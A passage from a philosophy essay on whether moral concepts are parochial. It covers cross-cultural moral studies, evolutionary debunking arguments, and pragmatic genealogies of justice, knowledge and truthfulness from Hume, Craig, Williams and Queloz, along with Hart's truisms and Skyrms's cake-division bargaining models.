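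A different study points the other way. In *Are there different moral domains?*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa asked Mongolians Turiel's questions about the five kinds of offence Haidt distinguished: against care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. The participants treated all five as moral, meaning that an authority's permission would not make such acts right and that the acts would be wrong elsewhere too. So people who had no word for morality until the last century still think some acts are wrong whoever permits them. They may just count many more acts as wrong in this way than Turiel did.

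The philosopher Edouard Machery holds that morality is a historical invention that came from particular circumstances nobody yet understands well, and not from evolution. As Berniūnas reports, he argues in a 2018 chapter that if the division between moral and other norms were basic to human thought, every language would have words for it. Every language seems to have words for *good* and *bad* and some way of saying "ought", but many, according to the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, have no word for morality, or even for right and wrong.

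People can have a concept without a word for it, so the inference isn't conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on evolution also suggests that people may notice for themselves, even without naming it, that hurting someone matters in a way that breaking a custom does not. But the evidence for a separate moral category outside the West is mixed, and Machery's view would be a problem for Joyce's evolutionary account, which is supposed to explain why humans have moral concepts. If most humans have had only the broader idea of what one must do, natural selection may explain that idea, but it cannot explain why some societies came to treat a few obligations as a special kind. Joyce could answer that he needs only the broader idea, since a requirement that holds whatever one wants can be a matter of etiquette or religion.

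### What people praise everywhere

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) is the largest hand-coded survey of what people approve of. Curry and his colleagues theorise that morality consists of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. They searched an archive of ethnographies from 60 societies that anthropologists had chosen to represent the world's regions, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven as good or bad.

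They made 962 such observations, and in 961 people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance. On average, 4.4 of the seven values appeared in each society. Fairness appeared in the fewest societies, but each value was about as common in one region as in another. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each value, and again found most of the values in most societies.

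These results are about beliefs, and they support Street's claim that some evaluative judgements are very widespread. But this method made agreement fairly easy to find. A mention of "property rights" was enough to count as evidence that people thought it good to respect property. The rule about property covered theft from "your group at least", so a people who admired raiding their neighbours would not have counted as an exception. The theory also allows a cooperative act to be bad if it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank. Curry and colleagues explain the case from Chuuk in a similar way, as one form of cooperation overriding another. Darwin's bees could accept several of the seven, since a worker who kills a drone is helping her group.

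*Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (2024) makes the more general criticism that psychologists let theories of universal morality guide what they look for, and so overlook ideas specific to particular contexts. This criticism applies fairly well here, because the theory's list has no place for purity, which has no obvious connection with cooperation. A rule against widows eating fish would therefore count neither for nor against the theory.

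People also agree about particular cases more in outline than in detail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The overall pattern of preferences was the same in all 42 countries, but its strength varied considerably and was closely associated with how freely people in a country can choose and change their friends and partners. This, too, is evidence about beliefs, and interpreting it requires assuming that people answering in ten languages understood the question of what is acceptable in roughly the same way.

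That assumption is reasonable if thin concepts such as *good* and *ought* are as common as Wierzbicka's work suggests. Together with the Mongolian and Chinese studies, her work makes it likely that the thinnest normative concepts are found in almost all cultures, while the narrower category of the moral, as Turiel and many English speakers understand it, is more local. This fits Anscombe's view that the moral "ought", unlike the ordinary one, depends on a particular history.

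Shared vocabulary doesn't show that *good* and *ought* apply to the same things everywhere. A word that means "good" in every language can apply to knives, weather and harvests, and people who share the word can still have the kind of disagreement that Eklund imagines between surgeons. The evidence also comes from a single species. If all humans have these concepts because of their common biology, the concepts would be less accidental relative to particular human cultures, but not relative to other species, such as bees. However, people can learn local concepts from other cultures. English speakers who read about *yos* can learn what Mongolians mean by it, and a Mongolian student can learn why Americans put killing first.

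### Whether cultural evolution could find moral truth

Levy and Levy doubted that Street's dilemma applies to culture, because people who learn from one another may respond to evidence. The usual mechanisms of cultural evolution give this doubt little support. People who copy the successful will pick up true moral beliefs only if those beliefs tend to make people rich or admired. Copying the majority preserves whatever the majority already thinks, and competition between groups favours norms that help a group grow or win wars.

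Power may be different, because a coalition that makes rules has aims and natural selection does not. Cofnas shows how a realist could use this. Suppose early humans worked out some moral truths by reasoning, made rules based on them, and punished or expelled people who broke the rules. The rule-breakers would have left fewer descendants, and over many generations humans would have evolved a conscience that fitted the rules, and therefore the truth. Street's empirical premise would then be false, because moral knowledge would have guided the process that produced our moral instincts. Anthropologists have some evidence that early humans designed rules to protect individual freedom and advance their common interests.

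Cofnas thinks this could have happened but probably didn't. His broader reason is that the rules can be explained without moral truths. The weaker members of a band can gang up on a bully without grasping a truth about equality, because they already dislike being bullied. If people's desires explain the rules, there is no reason to add facts about what was right to the explanation.

This is a good argument against realists who think moral facts are something over and above human interests, but it has less force against a utilitarian like Sidgwick. If the right thing to do is whatever promotes the general happiness, a coalition that aimed at the common good was aiming at something close to the truth, whether or not its members thought of it that way. But they cared about the common good of their own band, and may have had few scruples about neighbouring bands. Because rule-makers have aims,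 we can also criticise norms as the young woman in Queloz's example criticised chastity. We can ask whose interests a rule served when a majority imposed it on women or on prisoners.

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks more recent history offers better evidence for moral knowledge. Many societies have moved towards liberal values, and he argues that the best explanation is that people have come to see that those values are correct. Williams doubted that agreement in ethics could ever have this kind of explanation. Cofnas sides with Williams here and offers two other causes. Many people support liberalism because they stand to gain from it. Richer, more orderly societies also encourage liberal values by suppressing violence and making it easier for people to empathise with others.

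Self-interest explains why slaves wanted slavery to end, but it doesn't explain very well why many people with nothing to gain campaigned against it. Explaining their opposition depends heavily on the second cause, empathy. Cofnas argues that evolution gave people empathy for reasons unrelated to moral truth, so beliefs based on it are also open to debunking. A realist will say that someone who empathises with a slave learns what it is like to suffer slavery, and that this is relevant to whether slavery is wrong. Cofnas could agree about the suffering and still ask how anyone knows that it matters, as Street asked about pain.

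## Genealogies that justify: Hume, Craig and Williams

A concept's history can count in its favour even if nobody discovered a moral truth along the way. If the need that gave rise to a concept is still with us, and the concept still meets it, we have a reason to go on using it. Honour, by contrast, lost much of its point once people could rely on police and courts. A vindicatory genealogy is an account of a concept's origin or function that strengthens our reasons to use it. Queloz compares the method to that of an archaeologist who works out what a mysterious object was for by imagining the lives of the people who used it. Since nobody recorded how people first came to think about justice or truth, he allows such accounts to be partly fictional, and calls them pragmatic genealogies.

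### Hume on justice

The earliest full example is in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume points out that a lion needs a lot of food but is strong and quick enough to catch it, while an ox is slow but can live on grass. Humans need food, clothes and houses, and are badly equipped to get any of them alone. Living in society solves this problem, because people can combine their strength, specialise, and help one another through bad luck.

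Hume thought two things threatened to break society up. The first is people's limited generosity. He did not think people were very selfish, and noted that most heads of families spend most of their money on their wives and children. But a man who steals grain for his children is as much of a danger to his neighbours as one who steals for himself. The second is that possessions are scarce and easy to take. Nobody can steal your peace of mind, and someone who injures your body does not get the use of it, but stolen grain feeds the thief as well as it would have fed you.

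According to Hume, natural moral feeling makes things worse. People blame a man who cares only about his family, but they also blame one who puts a stranger before his family, so their untaught ideas of right and wrong reinforce their partiality. Hume's remedy is a convention under which each person leaves other people's possessions alone as long as they leave his alone. This requires no promises, just as two men can row a boat together without promising to keep time. Hume thought people acquire the ideas of justice, property, right and obligation only after they have such a convention.

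Hume supported this by imagining different circumstances. People do not usually divide up air and water, which are valuable but plentiful, and affectionate couples stop caring about what is "mine" and "thine". If everything were as plentiful as air, or if everyone loved everyone else as themselves, justice would be useless and nobody would have thought of it. In *Of Justice*, part of a later book, he called public utility the "sole origin" of justice. He also inferred in the *Treatise* that justice does not consist of eternal relations that reason discovers, since a change in human temper or circumstances would completely alter our duties. That inference is weaker, because Cobbe would have said that a principle can stay fixed where it has no application, as she thought the principle against murder would among immortals. But the example does show that people in a world of plenty would not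 need the concept of justice.

Hume then asks why people think of justice as a virtue, and not just as a sensible arrangement. In a large society, people easily lose sight of how one theft threatens the whole system. But they notice when others wrong them, and sympathy makes them share the uneasiness of victims they have never met. They call whatever causes this uneasiness vice, and come to apply the same standard to themselves. Parents, politicians and concern for one's reputation then strengthen the feeling. Hume denies that politicians could have invented it, because words like "honourable" would have meant nothing to people without natural feelings of approval. So he explains how people came to think of theft as wrong, but assumes that they already thought of some things as wrong.

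### Craig on knowledge

Philosophers have long tried to define knowledge, usually as true belief plus something else. Craig (1990) asked instead what people need the concept for. *Knowledge and the State of Nature* starts from people's need for true beliefs about their surroundings, which they cannot always get by themselves. Someone who wants to know whether there is a tiger nearby, for example, might ask a man up a tree, who may have a better view. But some people give wrong answers, so it helps to be able to mark the ones worth asking. Craig hypothesized that the concept of knowledge grew out of this need to pick out good informants.

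At first the concept would depend heavily on the person asking. A good informant for me is someone I can reach now, who is willing to tell me, and who is likely enough to be right for my purposes. But I may also want to recommend informants to my friends, or remember who could help me next year, and some of those friends will have more at stake than I do. So it is useful to have a concept that depends less on who is asking and why. People can then say that a thief knows where the jewels are even though he will never tell anyone.

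Craig thought this hypothesis explained why the usual definitions of knowledge nearly succeed. Good informants usually have justified beliefs and have reached them by a reliable method, so each definition describes something people look for in an informant. The hypothesis also explains why a lucky guess is not knowledge. A woman who reads the time from a stopped clock may happen to be right, but her having read that clock is not a good reason to choose her as an informant. If we insist on informants who would be good enough however much was at stake, we may begin to doubt, as sceptics do, that anyone knows anything.

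Knowledge is at most partly a normative concept, though to say that someone knows something is usually to recommend relying on her. Craig's example is useful here mainly because the need to get information from others is so general. It is hard to imagine a human society without it.

### Williams on truthfulness

Williams began *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) in much the same way. He imagined a small society whose members have a language but are often in different places, so that one may see a bear that the others can't. They do better if they pool what they learn. For this they need two virtues, which Williams called Accuracy (taking care to acquire true beliefs) and Sincerity (saying what one believes).

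These virtues benefit society as a whole, but not always the individual who has them. Someone who has found honey may prefer to keep quiet about it. Checking whether the tracks are a bear's takes effort, while everyone shares the result. If people were truthful only when they could see that it benefited them, others could rely on them only when they knew what those benefits were. The arrangement works much better if people value truthfulness for its own sake.

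Hume and Craig had already described concepts that outgrow the interests behind them, but Williams added a condition. A society must need its members to value truthfulness for itself, and the members must also be able to make sense of doing so by connecting it with other things they care about. For example, a liar uses her friend's trust to control what he believes and does. People who hate being controlled, and would be ashamed to treat a friend that way, can see why lying is wrong without thinking about how their society pools information. If people instead told the truth because they thought a god strikes liars dead, their belief would be just as useful, but it might not survive their learning why they had it.

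Williams then turned to history, because the need for information doesn't explain everything that people now mean by truthfulness. He discussed how the ancient Greeks came to expect the truth about the distant past, and how eighteenth-century writers came to prize being true to oneself. In his earlier lecture, he said that this kind of authenticity would never have developed if Western history had taken a different course. Accuracy and Sincerity answer a need that every society has, though each society gives them its own form.

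Queloz generalises the step that Williams added, calling a practice self-effacingly functional if it serves its function only because people's motives for taking part in it don't depend on its serving that function on each occasion. Hume's justice is an example. Returning a fortune to a miser may only harm the public, but if people returned property only when doing so did good, nobody's possessions would be secure.

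This also answers Nietzsche's objection to Rée, that nobody could have forgotten why unselfishness was useful. On Queloz's account, the members of Williams's society can know why truthfulness is useful and still refuse to lie when lying would be useful, so they don't have to forget its function, and nobody has to hide it from them. Someone who learns the function of truthfulness may even become more committed to it, whereas the young woman who learned the function of the concept of chastity lost confidence in it.

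### Liberal ideas did not win an argument

In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline*, Williams used "vindicatory" in a more demanding sense. He called an explanation of how people moved from one outlook to another vindicatory if it makes sense of both outlooks, and of the change, in terms that give both sides reason to see the change as an improvement. Explanations of scientific change often meet this standard. Einstein's theory of gravity gives nearly the same results as Newton's in most ordinary cases, so it explains why Newton's theory had worked so well. It also explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's followers had already recognised as a problem, which Williams would call a crisis of explanation.

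The liberal victory over the old European order does not meet Williams's standard, because the two sides shared no terms for settling the argument. The victory came out of a different kind of crisis, in which people lost confidence in the authority of kings and nobles. Queloz (2017), in *Does Philosophy Have a Vindicatory History*, distinguishes histories of mere change from histories of discovery, in which people get some independent fact right, and histories of progress, in which they do better by their predecessors' standards. In these terms, the history of liberalism is largely one of mere change.

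Williams thought this affects what liberals can mean when they call the old order wrong. They can say it, but they are saying little more than that hierarchy fails by arguments designed to make it fail. Some liberals claim to know by intuition that people are equal. Williams replied that this claim implies a different history, one that would have to explain why most people in the past lacked the intuition.

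Even so, Williams thought liberals could keep their confidence, since the same history produced both them and their outlook. The philosopher Richard Rorty had proposed irony as a solution, in which a person is committed to liberalism as a citizen but views this commitment with detachment as a thinker. Williams doubted that anyone can divide herself like this, and thought there was no problem for irony to solve. In his view, a person can act on her ideas, try to make better sense of them, and study where they came from. Doing all three is difficult only because it is difficult to think about several things at once.

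Some convictions are also so basic that nothing more basic can support them. Williams's example is the belief that every human being deserves equal consideration. A liberal knows that most people in the past did not share this belief. But when she considers whether to ignore someone's interests, she thinks that everyone counts, without adding "for people like me".

This is a good description of what it is like to have a conviction, and Williams is right that the lack of a vindicatory history is not itself an objection to an idea. But a French nobleman in 1780 might have found it just as obvious that some people are born to rule, and his outlook was also a product of its history. Williams shows that a liberal need not give up her ideas when she learns that they are contingent, but he gives her no argument to offer the nobleman.

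A need-based account might do a little more. Queloz (2024) notes in *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering* that Williams sketched one for political liberty, starting with a more general idea of freedom and then bringing in the history of liberalism. A servant who resents his master's orders has a concern that liberal ideas can meet, even if he has never heard of them. This would matter to the nobleman only if he cared about the servant's resentment.

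### Whether an invented society proves anything

Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, argues that Queloz's method is unreliable because it starts from imaginary people. Simplified, his reconstruction of the argument goes as follows.

1. In an imagined society, a practice would probably develop because it met certain needs.
2. The members of that society therefore have reason to keep it.
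3. We have much the same practice, needs and circumstances.
4. So the best explanation of why we have the practice is that it meets those needs for us.
5. So we have reason to keep it too.

Smyth first criticises the third step. People in an imagined society without farms or shops would take up hunting because they would otherwise starve. We also need food, live near animals and can make weapons, but it would be absurd to conclude that hunting keeps modern Western societies fed. Queloz had suggested that genealogists can avoid such mistakes by choosing very general needs that people probably have everywhere. Smyth answers that describing the two societies in more general terms only hides the differences between them. He argues that we have to describe our own society in as much detail as it took to make hunting likely in the imagined one, and he asks why we would need the imagined society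 once we had investigated our own that thoroughly.

Smyth also tells his own story, in which roughly two hundred elves, whose skins come in five colours, live badly because they all take turns at every job. One suggests that they specialise, and another that they assign jobs by colour, so that the green elves hunt and fish, the brown ones heal the sick, and so on. They prosper, and the colours become important social categories. Humans also have different skin colours and need to divide up their work, so by the five steps above, we should conclude that we have racial concepts because they help us divide labour, and be grateful for them. Smyth points out that we know this is false because historians and philosophers have studied the actual origin of these concepts. Charles Mills, for example, argued that they served to rationalise European conquest and slavery.

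The elves, however, have little need for the concept of race. They need to divide their work, but they could do that by drawing lots or by letting each elf do what she is good at. Hume's case is stronger because it is hard to see how people with limited generosity and scarce goods could manage without some rule about who keeps what. So a genealogist has to show that a concept meets a need better than the alternatives would, and the five steps leave this out. Smyth could still rightly insist that we can learn what the concept of race does now only from its real history.

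Peter Kail raises a different doubt in a review of Queloz's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He reads Hume's account as a serious guess about what happened after families formed, not as fiction. Hume did call the state of nature "a mere philosophical fiction", but Kail takes him to mean the war of solitary individuals that Thomas Hobbes had described. Hume's own starting point is families brought together by sexual attraction and affection for children. Kail's reading fits most of the text. But Hume also says that every parent has to set rules about possessions to keep the peace among the children, which suggests that he did not think human beings had ever lived entirely without justice.

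In his reply to critics, Queloz comes close to Kail's view. He says Hume was interested in real origins, but ones too early for anyone to have documented. He also describes fiction and history as two phases of one method, in which the genealogist starts with a simple model and then adds the needs of particular times and places. In his summary of the book, Queloz adds that a model lets us change the conditions and see when a practice would lose its point, as Hume did when he imagined a world of plenty.

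This seems a good defence of using models to find hypotheses, but it does not make the models evidence. Whether we have a reason to keep a concept depends on what we need now and whether the concept provides it, which we can only learn by looking at our own society. Smyth allows that models might help with concepts whose history we know little about, but suspects that there are very few such concepts. *Good* and *ought* are almost certainly among these, since nearly every culture has them and nobody wrote down how they began. For those concepts a conjecture may be the best we can get, and we should hold it tentatively.

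### Whether usefulness is the right kind of reason

A pragmatic genealogy gives us a reason to have a concept, but it might seem to be the wrong kind of reason, because the concept could be useful even if nothing corresponded to it. A reviewer of Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* agrees that truthfulness is useful but questions whether it follows that there are any truths of the kind Williams wants. The philosopher Alexander Prescott-Couch worries about the effect on our motives. If we explain all our deepest values by their usefulness, he thinks, we may come to believe that most of them matter only because they are useful.

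Queloz answers Prescott-Couch by distinguishing two kinds of reasons. My friend's trust in me is a reason not to lie to him. Societies' need for people who value truthfulness is a reason to be someone who counts his trust as a reason. Learning the second reason does not give me an extra reason to be honest with my friend or compete with the first. Similarly, the value of happiness differs from the value of having the concept of happiness. Queloz thinks a genealogy can reassure someone who suspected that her respect for truth was a relic of religion, so that she can go back to being honest for the usual reasons.

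This works as an answer to Prescott-Couch, but it does not remove the first worry. Joyce's account of obligation has almost the same structure as Williams's account of Sincerity. In both, people cooperate more dependably if they don't stop to ask whether cooperating benefits them. Joyce takes his account as a reason to doubt that there are any obligations, while Williams takes his as a reason to go on valuing truthfulness. They differ over what the concepts presuppose. Joyce thinks that to believe in an obligation is to believe in a demand that exists whatever anyone wants, and a useful belief in such a demand could easily be false. Williams thinks truthfulness has intrinsic value if we need to value it for itself and can make sense of doing so, so there is no further fact that our valuing might fail to match.

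Prescott-Couch objects that this is not enough, since people might need to value something for itself, and do so coherently, even though it is not valuable in itself. Queloz replies that this gap is easy to see when we study other people, since an anthropologist can record what a community values and think it worthless, but that when our own values survive examination, we can only ask whether the things we value are really valuable by using our own concepts, and by those concepts they are. Someone with Williams's view of value can accept this, but a realist will think it shows only that we would be unable to notice if we were mistaken, which is what worried Street about evolution.

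### Whose needs count

Every genealogist has to describe some needs as worth meeting, and relies on their own values to do so. Hume, for example, counted peace and secure possession as benefits. A warrior who despised a quiet life might accept Hume's whole account of the origin of justice and conclude that justice is for the timid.

Queloz accepts this. He thinks nobody can judge a concept without caring about something, and says that these accounts, including Hume's, are for people who already care about right and wrong, not for the amoralist, who doesn't. A genealogy shows only that if you care about a need, you should care about the concept that meets it. Queloz's only restriction is that the need must not be too closely bound up with the concept. This makes the method less circular than Enoch's defence of our beliefs about survival, which relied on the belief that survival is good. A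 person can want her neighbours to leave her grain alone before she has any view about justice, so her desire can support the concept of justice independently.

The conditional form also makes it important to ask who benefits. Hume claimed that without justice society would dissolve into a state far worse than the worst society, so every individual gains from it. Smyth objects that a person whom the law treats as someone else's property would be better off if society did dissolve. Hume himself admitted that politicians help to instil respect for property in large societies. Smyth adds that none of us can tell whether we are in a similar position, to a lesser degree, until we look at how the institution works.

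Smyth seems right about the institution, but his example is less damaging to the concept of justice, since opponents of slavery often used that concept to attack it. Abolitionists called slaveholding "man-stealing", which makes sense only if some things rightfully belong to a person, starting with her own body. Genealogists can also include unequal power in the model from the beginning, as Miranda Fricker did in work on prejudice. In her version of Craig's society, people have to guard against ignoring a good informant because of who she is. But Smyth can reply that Fricker knew what to add because she had looked at real societies.

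Queloz's restriction causes more trouble for the thinnest concepts. To vindicate *reason* or *good* in this way, we would have to find a need the concept meets and then judge that meeting it is good or that we have reason to meet it, which already uses the concept we were trying to support. A genealogist can still explain what such concepts do, but she cannot offer independent grounds for confidence in them.

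### How far this answers the charge of parochialism

Where the method works, it gives people a reason to keep a concept they might have lacked had their history been different. It may also make that history seem less accidental. Hume thought the rule of stable possession was so simple and obvious that humans could not have gone long without it. But authenticity remains an accident of Western history, and Williams accepted this.

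Genealogies of this kind do not show that other creatures could grasp our concepts or would need them. Hume's argument implies that some would not need the concept of justice, since he ties justice to scarcity combined with limited generosity. So a successful genealogy may confirm that a concept has a point only for creatures with certain needs. That is not a problem for people who have those needs, just as the concept "poisonous to humans" is not a problem for humans.

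The charge that our concepts are unprivileged is harder to answer. A genealogist can show that having some concept of property is better than having none, but rival concepts might meet the same need. In one village a farm rightfully belongs to the eldest son when the owner dies, and in another it belongs to all the children equally. Both rules keep the peace, and both give people a concept of the rightful owner that guides what they do, but the two concepts pick out different people. Queloz admits that very general needs leave the content of our concepts largely open, and uses local needs to explain the rest. If farms in the first village are too small to divide, for example, its people have a reason to prefer their own rule, provided that they care more about keeping farms whole than about treating children alike. A younger daughter may care more about equal treatment, and so lack that reason.

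## Which needs behind our concepts other kinds of creature would share

The two villages need a rule of inheritance because farms are scarce and farmers die. Immortal creatures who didn't need farms would have no use for one. A concept that serves a need is only as general as that need. To test how general the need is, we can imagine changing something about the creatures who use the concept and ask whether they would still want it.

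### Creatures that can only watch

Queloz thinks the concept of causation would be pointless for intelligent trees. The example comes from Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964), but Dummett drew a weaker conclusion. Like Queloz, he thought the human concept of a cause is closely connected with acting on purpose. If one event causes another, anyone who can bring about the first can do so for the sake of the second. But he was inclined to think that the trees could have "some kind of concept of cause" that differed from ours.

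To show how a concept of cause might differ from ours, Dummett imagined trees watching a world in which events run in reverse. An apple rolls along the ground, gathers speed, bounces and leaps up to attach itself to a branch. The trees could explain the leap by earlier events only as an extraordinary coincidence among the molecules of the soil, so they would do better to explain it by later ones. Dummett saw no particular difficulty in a concept of cause that worked in this direction. But an agent who used it would have to make sense of doing something today so that something else would have happened yesterday, which seems absurd. In *The Practical Arrow*, Price reads Dummett as suggesting that causal thinking might not depend on agency, though Price himself thinks it does.

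A creature that lacks one of our capacities may still need a concept related to ours. Dummett's trees never have to decide how to move, but they do form beliefs, and a tree that wonders whether it will rain has to tell good evidence from bad. Dummett also supposes that the trees can talk to one another, so one could lie about the weather, and the others would then have a use for some concept with which to criticize the lie.

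### Hart's truisms

In "Laws and Morals", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked which rules a society must have if its members are to survive together. His answer relied on five truisms about people, each of which might have been false.

- People are vulnerable to one another. Some animals have shells that make them almost immune to attack by their own kind, and if people were like that, there would be one less obvious reason to forbid killing.
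- People are roughly equal. Nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long, so nearly everyone gains from mutual restraint. If a few were vastly stronger, the weak would have to submit to them on the best terms they could get.
- Their altruism is limited. Angels would never be tempted to harm anyone and would not need rules against it, while devils who would destroy others at any cost to themselves could not live by rules.
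- Their resources are limited. Crops have to grow and food has to keep until someone eats it, so people need some form of property. Once they divide up their work, they also need ways to exchange things and make promises.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited. Most people can see the advantages of restraint, but some will cheat, so large societies need organised punishment.

Hume had already traced justice to scarcity and limited generosity, and Hart added an account of the kind of necessity this gives the rules. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could extract their food from the air. For them, rules against violence and theft would lose the "necessary nonarbitrary status" they have for us. Hart called this a natural necessity, meaning that the rules are necessary for as long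 as people and their world stay roughly as they are. Legal systems have such rules by more than coincidence, though the meaning of the word "law" does not require them. A concept can therefore depend on contingent facts about a species and still be much less arbitrary than a legal age of majority.

Hart also distinguished reasons for a rule from its causes. People's ability to kill one another is a reason to forbid killing. Psychologists might discover that no society keeps up a moral code unless it feeds its infants in a certain way, but this would not be anyone's reason for having the code. Similarly, we may have a concept because it helped our ancestors reproduce, but that is not a reason to use it.

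Hart admitted that his minimum rules out very little. A legal system could meet it by protecting slave-owners from violence and theft while leaving a large slave population unprotected. He thought that beyond survival, people's purposes in living together conflict too much to justify adding many requirements to this minimum.

### Sorting the concepts

Another of Hart's examples shows that different normative concepts depend on different facts. Human bodies change slowly enough for us to recognise one another. If they changed shape as quickly and irregularly as quicksilver, we could still weigh what to do, and two strangers could still divide a loaf fairly on the spot. But a promise would be worth little if you could never again find the person who made it, and nobody could hold a thief responsible the next day.

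The table sorts some normative concepts by what a creature must be like to need them. The sorting is conjectural because nobody has observed the creatures in the last column.

| Concept | Who would need it | Who might not |
|---|---|---|
| Reason, ought | Any creature that weighs considerations before acting | One that acts only on reflex |
| Fairness | Creatures that want the same scarce things, or can get what they want only together | An intelligent animal that lives and hunts alone |
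| Promise | Creatures that rely on what others will do later and can recognise them again | Hart's shape-changers |
| Guilt | Creatures that need to repair relationships and do so through painful feelings about what they have done | One that repairs harm without distress |
| Desert | Creatures that resent wrongdoers and hold them responsible as individuals | One that treats a thief as we treat bad weather |
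| Duty to kin | Creatures that know their relatives and whose young need care | One that reproduces like a cod, which sheds millions of eggs and never meets its young |

The concept *reason* may be slightly more general than *ought*. Kant held that commands and the word "ought" do not apply to a perfectly good will, because it would already want what reason requires. A being with such a will would have reasons, but would never have to tell itself to act on them. It might still need *ought* to advise people like us.

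The concepts lower in the table are harder to place because their position depends on how we describe them. Any creature that depends on partners will need something that makes wrongdoers put things right. If we call that guilt, guilt is nearly as general as fairness. But if guilt has to include the remorse Cobbe described, which torments someone whose crime nobody will ever discover, then only creatures with certain emotions will have it. When we describe a concept more broadly, more creatures will need it, but we learn less about the concept we actually have.

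### Dividing a cake

Even creatures with the same need may meet it in different ways. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied a simple case in which two people each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each gets what she asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Neither is needier or more entitled than the other. Skyrms (2007) says that an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do", but is a way of investigating how the arrangements we observe could have evolved and which alternatives were possible.

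Suppose that people can demand only a third, a half or two thirds. Each row shows what a person with that demand receives.

| Her demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

People meet at random, and demands that bring above-average returns become more common, either because people imitate the successful or because the successful have more children. If everyone demands half, everyone gets half. A newcomer who demands a third gets a third, and one who demands two thirds gets nothing. Neither does as well as the rest, so both demands die out and the population is stable.

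A population is also stable if half its members demand a third and the other half demand two thirds. The modest always get their third. The greedy get two thirds from a modest person and nothing from another greedy one, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half gets it from the modest and nothing from the greedy, so she averages a quarter, less than everyone else. If the greedy increased to 60 per cent, their average would fall to about 0.27 and their numbers would drop again.

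Everyone in the mixed population would be better off if they all demanded half, but nobody can bring this about alone. As long as the others remain evenly split, demanding half yields more than demanding a third only if more than a third of the population demands half.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, simulated a finer version in which people divide ten dimes. Of 100,000 populations with random starting points, 62,209 ended up with everyone demanding five dimes. Another 27,469 settled into a mix of people demanding four and people demanding six, 8,801 into a mix of three and seven, and nearly all the rest into a mix of two and eight. In other versions, between 57 and 63 per cent of starting points led to equal division. A population stuck in an unequal mix can escape if enough people happen to experiment at once, but this could take a very long time. In a population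 of 10,000 split between demands of four and six, 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to try demanding five simultaneously.

Equal division does much better if people bargain with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms simulated 10,000 players on a grid. Each played with the eight players around them and then copied the most successful of those neighbours. Everyone came to demand five of the ten dimes in more than 99.5 per cent of trials, after about sixteen generations on average. A small group of players who demand five can spread because they mostly deal with one another. On a straight border between such a group and a mix of players who demand four or six, a player who demands six collects at most thirty dimes from eight neighbours, while the players across the border who demand five collect thirty-five.

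Equal division also spreads outside the grid if people meet others who make the same demand somewhat more often than chance would predict. In the game with three demands, suppose that one meeting in five is with someone who makes the same demand, and the others are random. The population then settles at five modest people for every three greedy ones, and both types still average a third. But a newcomer who demands half now averages 0.35, so her demand spreads. In a reply to critics, Skyrms says that a small amount of this kind of correlation makes equal division the outcome from any starting point, and that he meant to make only a modest claim about explaining the origin of justice.

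A modest conclusion seems right, because the results depend on the model. D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998) argue that a more realistic model undermines Skyrms's account. Neil Tennant, in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, gives the three demands a simple genetic basis in a species that reproduces sexually, and gets very different results. Alexander and Skyrms point out that people who play this game always split equally. Their model predicts this for most populations, but that does not show how people came to do it.

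The results also depend on the players being unable to tell who is who. Suppose one of any two players is always visibly larger, and by custom the larger demands two thirds and the smaller one third. A player who demands less gets less, and if either demands more, both get nothing. So this custom is also stable, and like equal division it wastes nothing. The need to divide things without waste rules out many customs, including the mix of greedy and modest, but both equal division and this custom meet it.

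### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Some philosophers and psychologists think that morality as a whole arose from the need to cooperate. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016), argues that ideas of fairness began when early humans came to depend on partners for food. Chimpanzees can mostly feed themselves, but a human who hunted large animals needed help. Tomasello thinks partners came to regard one another as equally deserving because they recognized that either of them might play either role, and that whoever played it had to meet the same standard. In experiments by his group, three-year-olds shared a reward more equally when they had pulled it in together than when they had got it separately, and chimpanzees showed no such tendency. If he is right, intelligent creatures that could each get food alone would have had much less need to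 develop ideas of fairness.

In *The Ethical Project* (2011), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that ethics began as a set of rules to remedy failures of altruism. Our ancestors cared about other members of their group, but unreliably, so they quarrelled and had to spend a lot of time making peace. Kitcher counts changes in ethics as progress when they better serve this original function or a later one. He allows that two traditions might both keep making progress without ever agreeing.

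Sterelny and Fraser (2016), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, use a similar history to defend a kind of realism. They argue that people had to choose partners and be chosen as partners, and that the easiest way to get a good reputation was usually to deserve it. As societies became more complicated, people also needed settled expectations about property, work and family. Some ways of living together make cooperation more beneficial than others, whatever anyone believes about them. Sterelny and Fraser identify moral truths with maxims that belong to nearly optimal sets of norms, which are sets that would help to generate high and "appropriately distributed" profits from cooperation if people adopted them.

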